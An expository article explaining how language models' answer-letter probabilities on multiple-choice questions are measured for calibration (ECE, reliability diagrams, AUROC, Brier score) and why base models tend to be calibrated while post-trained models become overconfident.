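# Why option-letter probabilities make language models look well calibrated on multiple-choice questions

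## Letter probabilities and what it means for them to be calibrated

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single letter. Researchers often test these models on multiple-choice questions where each option has a letter and only the letter counts as the answer. Because the letter is a single token, the probability the model gives it can serve as the model's confidence in that answer. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often its answers are right. For example, if it gives 70% to its answer on each of a thousand questions, about 700 of those answers should be right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large models trained only to predict the next token were well calibrated.

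### From a lettered question to a number

A typical test question reaches the model in this form:

```
Question: Which planet has the shortest year?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
```

The text breaks off where the answer should begin, so the next token is the answer. For each token $y$ in its vocabulary $V$, the model computes a score, the logit $L(y;x)$, where $x$ stands for all the text so far. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, write it as

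$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(L(y;x))}{\sum_{z \in V} \exp(L(z;x))}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to one. The result is the next-token distribution, which covers the whole vocabulary. Some of the probability therefore goes to tokens other than the four letters that could follow "Answer:", such as "The", "Mercury" or a line break.

Suppose the model gives 0.60 to B, 0.12 to A, 0.06 to C and 0.02 to D. These are raw letter probabilities. Their sum, the letter mass, is 0.80, and the remaining 0.20 lies on tokens that name no option. Many researchers divide by the letter mass so that the options alone sum to one. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the set of valid letters, the renormalised letter probability of a letter $l$ is

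$$\tilde{P}(l) = \frac{P(l)}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{L}} P(k)}$$

which turns the 0.60 for B into 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The model's confidence on the question is the probability of the letter it ranks highest, so here it is 0.60 or 0.75, depending on the definition. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, point out that papers commonly report calibration results for both quantities under one name, and that the results can differ considerably.

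Researchers also obtain letter probabilities in different ways. Karmakar and Chatterjee had each model generate one token, requested the probabilities of the 200 most likely tokens, and picked out the valid letters among them. Plaut and colleagues let the model write a short reply, searched it for the first "A.", "B." and so on, and recorded the raw probability of that letter when the model produced it. They gave a reply with no recognisable answer a confidence of zero and counted it as wrong.

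The letters matter because each is a single token. An option in words usually takes several tokens, so its probability is the probability of the first token times that of the second given the first, and so on. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that these products sum to at most one over a list of options, with any remainder going to other text. Unlike a letter, an answer in words can also be paraphrased, which splits its probability. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of the first American president, where the model has to divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", even though they are the same answer.

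The probabilities also depend on temperature, a positive constant $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax. At $T = 1$ the distribution is unchanged. Lowering the temperature sharpens it, with the top token's probability approaching 1 as $T$ approaches zero. Raising the temperature flattens it towards equal probabilities. The effect on the planet question is as follows.

| Letter | Raw, $T=1$ | Renormalised, $T=1$ | Renormalised, $T=0.5$ | Renormalised, $T=2$ |
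|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.150 | 0.038 | 0.230 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.750 | 0.951 | 0.514 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.075 | 0.010 | 0.162 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.094 |
| Sum | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B has the highest probability in every column, so changing $T$ changes the model's confidence but not its answer or its exam score. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used this to correct a classifier's confidence without changing any of its decisions. They chose the single value of $T$ that best fitted a set of held-out examples.

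Two versions of one model can give very different probabilities for the same question. Developers train a base model only to predict the next token of text, by raising the probability of the token that actually came next. They turn it into a post-trained model by training it further on examples of instructions and good replies, on human preferences between replies, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Public chat assistants are post-trained. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) treat the next-token distribution over A, B, C and D as an ordinary classifier's prediction, and note that it is often calibrated for base models. Post-trained models tend to be overconfident. Softmax gives both kinds of model outputs in the form of probabilities, without guaranteeing that they match any real-world frequency.

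### Calibration, the reliability diagram and ECE

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 in which a forecaster compared 123 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions when the forecast probability was between 40 and 49%. That is 53%, so these forecasts were a little low. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, because a single forecast of 45% is consistent with both rain and a dry day.

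Guo and colleagues express the ideal as a conditional probability. With $c$ for the classifier's confidence in its top answer, the condition is

$$\Pr(\text{top answer correct} \mid c = p) = p \qquad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

A model is calibrated if, among all questions on which its confidence equals $p$, the share of correct answers is $p$. Nakkiran and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on which source the questions come from. For example, a model could be overconfident in law and underconfident in geography, and still look calibrated on an exam that mixes the two.

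This definition is hard to apply directly because confidence is continuous, and hardly any two questions share exactly the same value. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's mean confidence with the fraction of its answers that are correct. A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means overconfidence, since the model was right less often than its confidence implied, and a point above it means underconfidence. (Some descriptions reverse this, which is correct only if the axes are swapped.) The plot does not show how many answers each point represents, so careful papers add a histogram.

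Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$. For example, a model might answer ten questions with confidences of 0.42, 0.46, 0.50, 0.54, 0.58, 0.82, 0.86, 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98. Suppose the answers at 0.42, 0.50 and 0.86 are wrong and the other seven are right. Grouping the answers into two bins gives this table.

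| Bin | Questions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower five | 5 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 (underconfident) |
| Upper five | 5 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 (overconfident) |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10, or ten percentage points.

The ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins and the number of questions, as well as on the model. If all ten questions go in one bin, the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.70 and the ECE is zero, because the underconfident half cancels the overconfident half. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) describes this cancellation as a general weakness of fixed bins. Narrower bins reduce it, but each then holds fewer answers, which makes its accuracy noisier. With five answers per bin, as in the table, the accuracy can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and each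 of these is at least 0.10 away from both 0.50 and 0.90. The ECE therefore could not have been below 0.10 whichever answers were right, so the table's ECE is not evidence that the model is miscalibrated. Real evaluations use hundreds or thousands of questions for this reason.

There are two common ways to draw the bins. Equal-width bins divide the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. Guo and colleagues used 15 of them, and Karmakar and Chatterjee used ten. For the questions above, six of ten such bins would be empty. According to Nixon and colleagues, neural networks give most of their predictions a high confidence, so one or two crowded bins at the top determine nearly all of the ECE. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of predictions, so their edges depend on the data. Kadavath and colleagues used ten of these. In tests on image classifiers, Nixon and colleagues found that equal-count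 bins gave more stable rankings when the number of bins changed, and *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also reports that they are more robust. Nixon and colleagues also found that the choice of measure could drastically change the ranking of methods for repairing calibration. If one paper reports an ECE of 4% and another reports 6%, the figures may therefore differ only because the papers used different bins.

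ECE also depends on which probabilities go into the bins. It usually takes only the top option of each question, so the planet question would contribute one prediction, B at 0.75. The alternative is to score every option as a separate prediction. The question then contributes four: B at 0.75, A at 0.15, C at 0.075 and D at 0.025. To be well calibrated on this measure, the model must also give accurate probabilities to its lower-ranked options, so those at 0.15 must be correct 15% of the time. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that calibration of the top option is a much weaker property than calibration of the full set of probabilities, and that authors do not always notice the difference. But the many tiny probabilities of very unlikely options are easy to get nearly right, and Nixon and colleagues observe that they can mask the error elsewhere. Kadavath and colleagues include every option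 in their calibration charts but only the top one in their ECE, so the ECE does not exactly summarize the charts. They say that using only the top option makes the ECE larger than it would otherwise be.

### What calibration leaves out

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the top option is correct, and it can change independently of calibration. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an old five-layer image classifier, with a newer 110-layer network on the same images. The newer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet. Its confidence was higher than LeNet's by more than the gain in accuracy justified.

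Discrimination, unlike calibration, is the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes this contrast as one between relative and absolute confidence. Discrimination depends only on whether correct answers have higher scores than incorrect ones, not on the values of the scores. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The ten questions above give 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.76.

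A guesser that gives 25% to each of four options on every question and picks one at random best shows why all this is necessary. Its confidence and accuracy are both 0.25, so its ECE is zero apart from sampling noise, and its reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal. It gets this result without using any information about the questions. Its AUROC is 0.5 because it has the same confidence in every answer, so its confidence can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

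*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes a real model very like the guesser. It was fitted to a telemarketing dataset, and the fitting procedure had rounded every coefficient but the intercept to zero. The model therefore assigned each person the same probability, 11.9%, and the actual rate was 11.3%. Its calibration error of 0.6% was the lowest of all the methods compared, and only its AUROC of 0.500 showed that it couldn't tell people apart. A more accurate classifier can have the same problem. *JUCAL* (2026) considers replacing a classifier's top probability on every example with the classifier's overall accuracy. A model that gets 70% of an exam right would then report 0.70 for every answer. Its accuracy would be unchanged and its ECE would be zero, but the probabilities would no longer help anyone tell which 30% to distrust.

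*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) argues that this problem extends beyond ECE, because always predicting the base rate scores at least as well as informative prediction on all previously known calibration measures. A model can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Plaut and colleagues imagine a model whose confidence is 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. Its AUROC is 1, and a cut-off at 0.85 would catch every mistake. Yet if half its answers are wrong, its ECE is 0.45, mostly because answers with a confidence of 0.8 are never correct.

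The Brier score takes both properties into account. It is the mean squared difference between the probability $p_n$ and the outcome $y_n$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\mathrm{Br} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} (p_n - y_n)^2$$

Lower is better. A forecaster can only worsen the expected score by reporting something other than an honest best estimate. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out the split that the meteorologist Allan Murphy derived in 1973:

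$$\mathrm{Br} = \mathrm{REL} - \mathrm{RES} + \mathrm{UNC}$$

Reliability (REL) is the mean squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency observed at that probability, so it measures miscalibration. Resolution (RES) measures how far those frequencies are from the overall average $\bar{y}$, and it is zero for a constant forecast. Uncertainty (UNC) is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, the score of a forecast that always states the average. A forecast beats that score only if its RES exceeds its REL. Resolution is similar to discrimination, but it ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that always predicts the opposite of the truth, which has the highest possible resolution and the worst possible reliability.

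For the guesser, REL and RES are both zero, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term, 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The model in the ten-question example got 70% right, yet its top answers score slightly worse, at 0.189. Its uncertainty term is higher, at 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, because it is harder to predict whether a given answer is right when 70% are right than when 25% are. The fair benchmark for the model is therefore 0.21, which it beats. Kadavath and colleagues found the same effect on programming tasks, where small models got low Brier scores because nearly everything they wrote was wrong, which made failure easy to predict. Scoring every option removes the distortion, because exactly one option in four is then correct for any model. On that basis, the guesser still scores 0.1875, and a model that puts all its probability on the right letter scores zero.

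A large base model's reliability diagram over letters has points along the diagonal, whereas the guesser's has a single point. The model's answers at 90% are right more often than its answers at 50%. A constant forecast can't produce this pattern, so the model's probabilities must reflect some information about the questions. But the model also worked under favourable conditions: it saw a short list that contained the answer, it could choose any option with one token, and in many studies the researchers rescaled its probabilities to sum to one. These conditions raise the question of what a good reliability diagram over letters shows about the model.

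## How well calibrated letter probabilities are, and for which models

The main evidence that base models are well calibrated over letters begins with Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Earlier studies had typically found that language models' probabilities needed adjusting to match real frequencies, but two results from just before their paper were more encouraging. The developers of Gopher, a large model from 2021, had briefly examined calibration on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and found promising results. The group behind BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests for language models, had reported that calibration improved with model size. Kadavath and colleagues tried a question format used by the Gopher team on many more tasks.

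### The experiments on base models

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" reports tests of four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). All four had the same design and were trained on 850 billion tokens of text. The questions came from MMLU, every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, and three harder or more specialised sets: TruthfulQA, which sets true statements against tempting false ones; QuALITY, which has questions about long passages; and LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning.

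Each prompt listed the options as (A), (B), (C) and so on and ended with "Answer:", and the researchers measured the probabilities the model gave to the labels. In this format the largest models were well calibrated on all five collections, including LogiQA, which was difficult for language models of the time. Larger models had sometimes done worse than smaller ones on TruthfulQA, but this did not happen when the prompt listed the options before the model answered.

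Calibration was a good deal poorer with BIG-Bench's default layout, which lists each option after the word "choice:" but gives it no letter, so the model has to write out its answer in full. Because both layouts show the options, the comparison tests the effect of the letters rather than the effect of seeing a list. Kadavath and colleagues also call it crucial that the model sees the options. They reason that probability would otherwise be split among paraphrases, but they give no measured comparison to support this.

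They also varied the number of solved examples placed before the question. Calibration was usually good with no examples (0-shot) and better with five (5-shot). They drew the examples at random from the test set itself, from the same task as the question in BIG-Bench and from any subject in MMLU. The examples could help by making it clear that a letter should come next or by showing what kind of task it is, and the experiment does not separate the two.

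Calibration error fell in almost all cases as the models grew. Accuracy also rose with size, so the researchers checked whether better calibration was a by-product of getting more answers right. They plotted each BIG-Bench task's ECE against its accuracy, rescaled so that chance performance was zero and a perfect score was one, and found no noticeable correlation. The 52-billion-parameter model could do poorly on a task and still give probabilities that matched its low accuracy. However, some BIG-Bench tasks have far fewer questions than others, and noisy ECE values on the small ones could hide a weak correlation.

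Kadavath and colleagues present these results as curves and trend lines and give no ECE values in the text, so "well calibrated" is partly a judgement about how close a curve lies to the diagonal. All four models also belong to one series, which Plaut and colleagues describe as essentially a sample of one, so the finding needed support from other developers' models.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

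OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provided the best-known support a year later. It shows reliability diagrams for the base and post-trained models on the same subset of MMLU. The base model's points lie almost on the diagonal, and its ECE is 0.007, compared with 0.074 for the post-trained model.

These values are not directly comparable with an ECE that covers only the top option. According to the caption, the bins hold the model's probabilities for all four letters. If OpenAI calculated the ECE from the same points, a rough conversion is possible. Suppose that a model overstates its top option by an average of $g$, and that the four probabilities sum to one. It must then understate the other three by $g$ in total, so the four gaps add up to $2g$, and the average over four options is

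$$\frac{g + g}{4} = \frac{g}{2}$$

On that assumption, the figures correspond to about 0.014 and 0.15 for the top option alone. The conversion is approximate, because a bin can mix the top options of some questions with the lower options of others. Even so, the base model's error would be very small, and the post-trained model's error would be large enough to matter to anyone who treated its probabilities as accurate.

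On the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI used, GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after post-training. OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-4*, adds that reinforcement learning from human feedback does not improve exam performance, and lowers it unless the developers actively work to prevent this. Post-training therefore mainly changed how much probability the top letter received. It is harder to say what caused this change, because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or the details of its training, or explain in the caption how it chose the subset of questions.

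Comparisons within other model families show the same pattern. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B is well calibrated on MMLU, while its post-trained versions are significantly overconfident. Comparing versions of the same model is more informative than comparing unrelated models because the versions share the same base training.

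The stages of post-training may not all harm calibration equally. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, a version trained on examples of instructions and replies, and a version further trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour preferred replies over rejected ones. The last was significantly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated, which the researchers attribute to the kind of loss used at each stage. However, they measured meaning-level confidence, the share of a model's sampled responses that express the same answer, so the result only suggests what would happen to letter probabilities.

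### Sharper probabilities with much the same ranking

Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on versions of their models that they had further trained with reinforcement learning to be helpful and harmless. The probabilities looked very badly calibrated. They expected this, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's output on whatever earns the most reward. Simply raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three evaluations.

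Dividing the logits by 2.5 is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescaling the results to sum to one.

| Option | Before, $T=1$ | After, $T=2.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.970 | 0.690 |
| B | 0.020 | 0.146 |
| C | 0.007 | 0.096 |
| D | 0.003 | 0.068 |

This temperature corrects the mismatch when answers given 97% probability are right only 69% of the time. The same value worked for three evaluations, which suggests that post-training had mostly sharpened these models' letter distributions by a similar amount on each. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

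Plaut and colleagues tested a much wider range of post-trained models, with 14 chat models from seven series, including Llama, Mistral, Falcon and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. They drew up to 6,000 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets and used two wordings of the prompt, with no solved examples. Most of the models were clearly overconfident. Rescaling cannot be the cause, because the study recorded raw letter probabilities, and dividing them by their sum would only have raised the confidence further.

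More capable chat models were no better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 14 models. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found that calibration improved with size in base models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) had earlier compared two OpenAI models on practice material for the United States medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. This suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but two models that differ in many undisclosed ways are weak evidence for a trend.

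The results for discrimination were different. For the ten most accurate chat models, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, dataset and wording. More accurate models also tended to separate them better, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. Some of Plaut and colleagues' averages follow.

| Chat model | Accuracy | AUROC |
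|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

The trend is strong but has clear exceptions. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were almost equally accurate, but SOLAR's confidence was much less useful for telling which of its answers were right. Accuracy therefore does not fully determine how much information the probabilities contain about correctness.

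An overconfident model's probabilities can still help decide when it should decline to answer. If a model is calibrated, a user who accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 can expect no more than 5% of them to be wrong. With an overconfident model, more may be wrong, so the user has to find a suitable cut-off from questions with known answers. Plaut and colleagues did this with only 20 such questions. They then tested the models, giving one point for each right answer, nothing for declining to answer, and a penalty of one or two points for each wrong answer. The models scored substantially better when they could decline whenever their confidence fell below the cut-off. The researchers conclude that post-training distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it, but they did not test the base versions of these models, so their study cannot show how much was lost.

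### When nearly all the probability goes to one letter

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, repeated OpenAI's comparison on up to 20 models with public weights. These included base models, instruction-tuned models (post-trained to follow requests) and reasoning models (which write out long workings before they answer). The questions came from MMLU, a school science set, a set of arithmetic word problems recast as multiple choice, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to look up. The prompts contained three solved examples and asked for a single letter, and the researchers renormalised the letter probabilities.

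Instruction tuning increased the ECE in most model families because many of the tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question. This pattern was visible in the calibration plots. Müller and colleagues call it polarisation and distinguish it from ordinary overconfidence, in which the probabilities are too high but still vary with the question. For example, an overconfident model might assign 90% when 70% would be right, and 70% when 50% would be right. Mistral's models were a notable exception to this effect of instruction tuning.

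The reasoning models fell into two groups. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral selected one option early in their reasoning, and their probabilities became concentrated on one letter, as in the instruction-tuned models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 produced reasoning that covered several options and included doubts about them. Their probabilities stayed spread out, and their calibration was about as good as the base models' or better, though their reasoning was much longer.

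A reasoning model's letter probability also means something different from a base model's. The model predicts the letter from text that includes its own reasoning. If it ends that reasoning by stating that B is correct, B is almost certain to be the next token, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The probability may then reflect how clearly the model reached a conclusion and hide any earlier doubt.

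Müller and colleagues note that results for the reasoning models differed more by provider than by size or architecture. They suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers have not published enough about their training to test the hypothesis. The pattern also rests on only four families of reasoning models. In the wider comparison, provider alone cannot explain the difference, because Mistral's ordinary instruction-tuned models mostly avoided the collapse while its reasoning model did not.

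Müller and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a polarised model has lost all the information that separates right answers from wrong ones, so no later correction can restore it. A calibration plot alone can't establish this. For example, a model could answer two-option questions with a confidence of 0.9999 when it is right and 0.999 when it is wrong. Every answer would fall in the top bin and the plot would show a complete collapse, yet the AUROC would be 1 because every right answer ranks above every wrong one. A temperature of 5 would spread the two values out to 0.86 and 0.80. Müller and colleagues calculated AUROC but chose not to judge the models by it. Plaut and colleagues' results suggest that much of the ranking survived, at least in the more accurate chat models of 2024. The stronger claim holds only for models whose small remaining differences in confidence are unrelated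 to correctness.

Polarisation can also make a low ECE misleading, as it was for the guesser that gave every option 25%. Müller and colleagues point out that a nearly constant confidence can match a model's overall accuracy by coincidence. This is especially likely on easy tests. A model whose confidence is always 0.99 has an ECE of 0.01 on an exam where it gets 98% right, but 0.54 on one where it gets 45% right.

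The ECE was substantially higher on the arithmetic problems and GPQA than on MMLU. Müller and colleagues attribute this to letter probabilities becoming unreliable when a question needs several steps of reasoning. For a polarised model, lower accuracy alone would cause part of the increase.

### Results from 2026 on systems that return option probabilities

Some newer systems supply option probabilities as their main product. One is TypeSafe AI's Jev, which takes some information, a question and a fixed set of options, and returns a probability for each option without generating text. The company describes these probabilities as calibrated. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, comparing Jev with two instruction-tuned models with public weights, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. For these two models, they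 gave each option a short code, usually a letter, turned off written reasoning, and renormalised the next-token probabilities of the codes. Before renormalisation, the codes already had nearly all the probability, with a median total of 0.997 for Qwen and 1.000 for Gemma.

The researchers pooled 279,925 answers from 22 datasets with a fixed set of options and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) for the top option in 15 equal-width bins. It was 0.028 for Jev, 0.063 for Qwen and 0.208 for Gemma. Gemma's average confidence was 0.936, but only 72.8% of its answers were right, a gap that is also 0.208. The ECE can equal this gap only if no overconfidence in some bins is offset by underconfidence in others, so Gemma was overconfident across essentially the whole range.

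The pooled figures favour Jev more than some other summaries do. Three large datasets, two of them covering many languages, supplied 63% of the answers. When every dataset counts equally, Jev's mean ECE over the 22 datasets rises to 0.061. Over a wider group of 33 datasets that includes yes-or-no questions, Jev and Qwen are nearly equal at 0.074 and 0.075, and Gemma is at 0.184. The following results from Deußer and colleagues are for multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, with accuracy first and ECE second.

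| Dataset | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 98.8%, 0.005 | 98.0%, 0.007 | 93.2%, 0.048 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 95.5%, 0.019 | 94.9%, 0.019 | 82.9%, 0.128 |
| MMLU | 91.8%, 0.025 | 81.7%, 0.045 | 67.4%, 0.241 |
| BIG-Bench selection | 81.4%, 0.026 | 75.0%, 0.065 | 64.8%, 0.262 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 91.4%, 0.025 | 76.3%, 0.043 | 61.6%, 0.290 |
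| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | 83.9%, 0.014 | 79.4%, 0.032 | 53.7%, 0.286 |

A model that was always 100% confident would have an ECE equal to its error rate, so it is useful to compare the two. On these six tests, Gemma's ECE is between about 60% and 75% of its error rate, which is not far from that extreme. Even its low ECE of 0.048 on ARC mostly reflects how few questions it got wrong. Qwen's ECE is between 15% and 40% of its error rate, so its confidence is considerably lower on questions it is more likely to get wrong. On MMLU, the more confident half of its answers were 97.6% correct, compared with 81.7% of all its answers. Qwen is post-trained too, so post-training doesn't always cause the severe miscalibration seen in Gemma. But the two models differ in size, developer and training, and the benchmark can't show which of these explains the difference in calibration.

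Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, and its largest calibration errors were on datasets where its accuracy was low. Its highest ECE, 0.279, was on a test of emotions in short messages, whose labels come from hashtags and are often unreliable. Calibration is measured against the labels, so a wrong label makes a sound probability look overconfident. Qwen and Gemma also had high ECEs on this test, about 0.25 and 0.40.

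Jev's good calibration on MMLU may not carry over to new questions if the model had already seen the test questions with their answers. Jev did better on subjects that require calculation (94.3%) than on the rest (91.3%), although its maker lists arithmetic as a weakness and it writes no working. Qwen and Gemma did worse on the calculation subjects. When Deußer and colleagues moved every option to a different letter, Jev's accuracy did not change, so it had not simply memorised which letter was correct. When they showed only the options, without the question, its accuracy fell to 31.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Neither check rules out this earlier exposure, which the researchers consider the most plausible explanation.

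Jev shows that a commercial system in 2026 can return well-calibrated option probabilities. It does not test the original finding about base models, because its architecture and training data are not public and TypeSafe AI may have trained it specifically to be calibrated.

### Which models can still be tested

Whether outsiders can measure letter probabilities depends on what the developer makes available. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues could get token probabilities for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo through OpenAI's API, but not the underlying logits. Deußer and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the probability of a text-generating model's answer is usually unavailable or unreliable. Without those probabilities, researchers can ask a model to state its confidence in words or sample its answers many times, but these methods measure different quantities. Results from older models are also a poor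 substitute, because post-trained models vary widely.

Models with public weights do not have this problem. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model once on a question and read the probability of every token in the vocabulary, as Deußer and colleagues did for Qwen and Gemma. Testing the claim that base models are well calibrated also requires the developer to have released the base version, as is the case for Llama-3.1-8B and the Mistral model that Nakkiran and colleagues studied. The most influential results, by contrast, came from Anthropic and OpenAI testing their own base models.

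Even a public base model may not produce usable letter probabilities. OpenAI says that GPT-4's base version needed careful prompting even to recognise that it should answer a question. When Müller and colleagues ran preliminary tests of their base models, the 20 most likely next tokens often included none of the four letters, so they tried four prompt layouts and favoured the one that gave the letters the most probability. They still had to leave out the base version of Gemma 3 27B, because no letter appeared among its 20 most likely tokens and their software gave no access to the rest. Published results for base models therefore come from models and prompts that already lead to a letter, and we can infer little from them about how the others would have done.

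## Why next-token training can produce calibrated letters

Developers train base models to predict text, so it is not obvious why many of these models give answer letters probabilities that match how often those letters are correct. The main explanation starts from the loss, the number that training is meant to minimize.

### The loss is lowest at the true frequency

For each token of training text, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.303 nats. The average loss over the text is the cross-entropy.

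Consider a two-option test and a group of questions on which the model gives its preferred letter a probability $q$. If that letter is right with frequency $a$, the average loss is

$$L(q) = -a \ln q - (1-a)\ln(1-q), \qquad L'(q) = \frac{q-a}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is negative when $q$ is below $a$ and positive when $q$ is above $a$, so the loss is lowest at $q = a$. A loss whose average is lowest at the true probability is called a proper scoring rule. Squared error, which the Brier score uses, is also a proper scoring rule.

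Suppose the model gives its letter 70% on these questions but is right on only 60% of them. Its average loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to about 0.673. Even 50%, which favors neither letter, would give a loss of 0.693, slightly lower than the loss at the overconfident 70%.

This calculation shows that true frequencies would be the best probabilities to give. A trained model may not give them, because training searches only the functions that one network can compute and usually stops well short of the lowest loss any model could reach. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the argument still holds under these conditions.

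### Relabelling the probabilities

Their answer requires much less than the best possible model. A finished model is locally loss-optimal, in their sense, if no relabelling of its probabilities would lower its average loss. Relabelling means changing the probabilities without looking at the questions again, for example by changing every 70% to 60% and every 90% to 85%. A model that meets this requirement may still be far from the best possible one, since someone who looked at the questions might lower the loss a great deal.

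Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its probabilities would lower its average loss. This holds for any strictly proper loss, meaning one whose average is lowest only when the predicted probability matches the true frequency. When a calibrated model gives events a probability of 70%, they happen 70% of the time, so no other number would give a lower loss. If a model is not calibrated, replacing each probability with the frequency observed at that probability lowers the loss.

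A proper loss therefore produces calibration only if training can find the relabellings that lower the loss. Logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed S-shaped curve, shows how this can fail. In one example from the paper, two classes are equally common. The input is spread evenly between −3 and 1 for the first class and between −1 and 3 for the second. Where the ranges overlap, each class has a true probability of 50%, and elsewhere only one class is possible. The best logistic curve rises smoothly through the overlap and gives the second class a probability of about 80% at the upper edge, where the true probability jumps from 50% to 100%. The curve is therefore badly calibrated even though it minimises a proper loss. Relabelling its outputs would lower the loss, but the result would no longer be a logistic curve.

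Deep networks are less restricted, because a few extra layers can compute a relabelling of the earlier layers' output. Some relabellings don't need extra layers. For example, multiplying the final layer's output by a constant has the same effect as changing the temperature, so a small change to a uniformly overconfident network would lower its loss.

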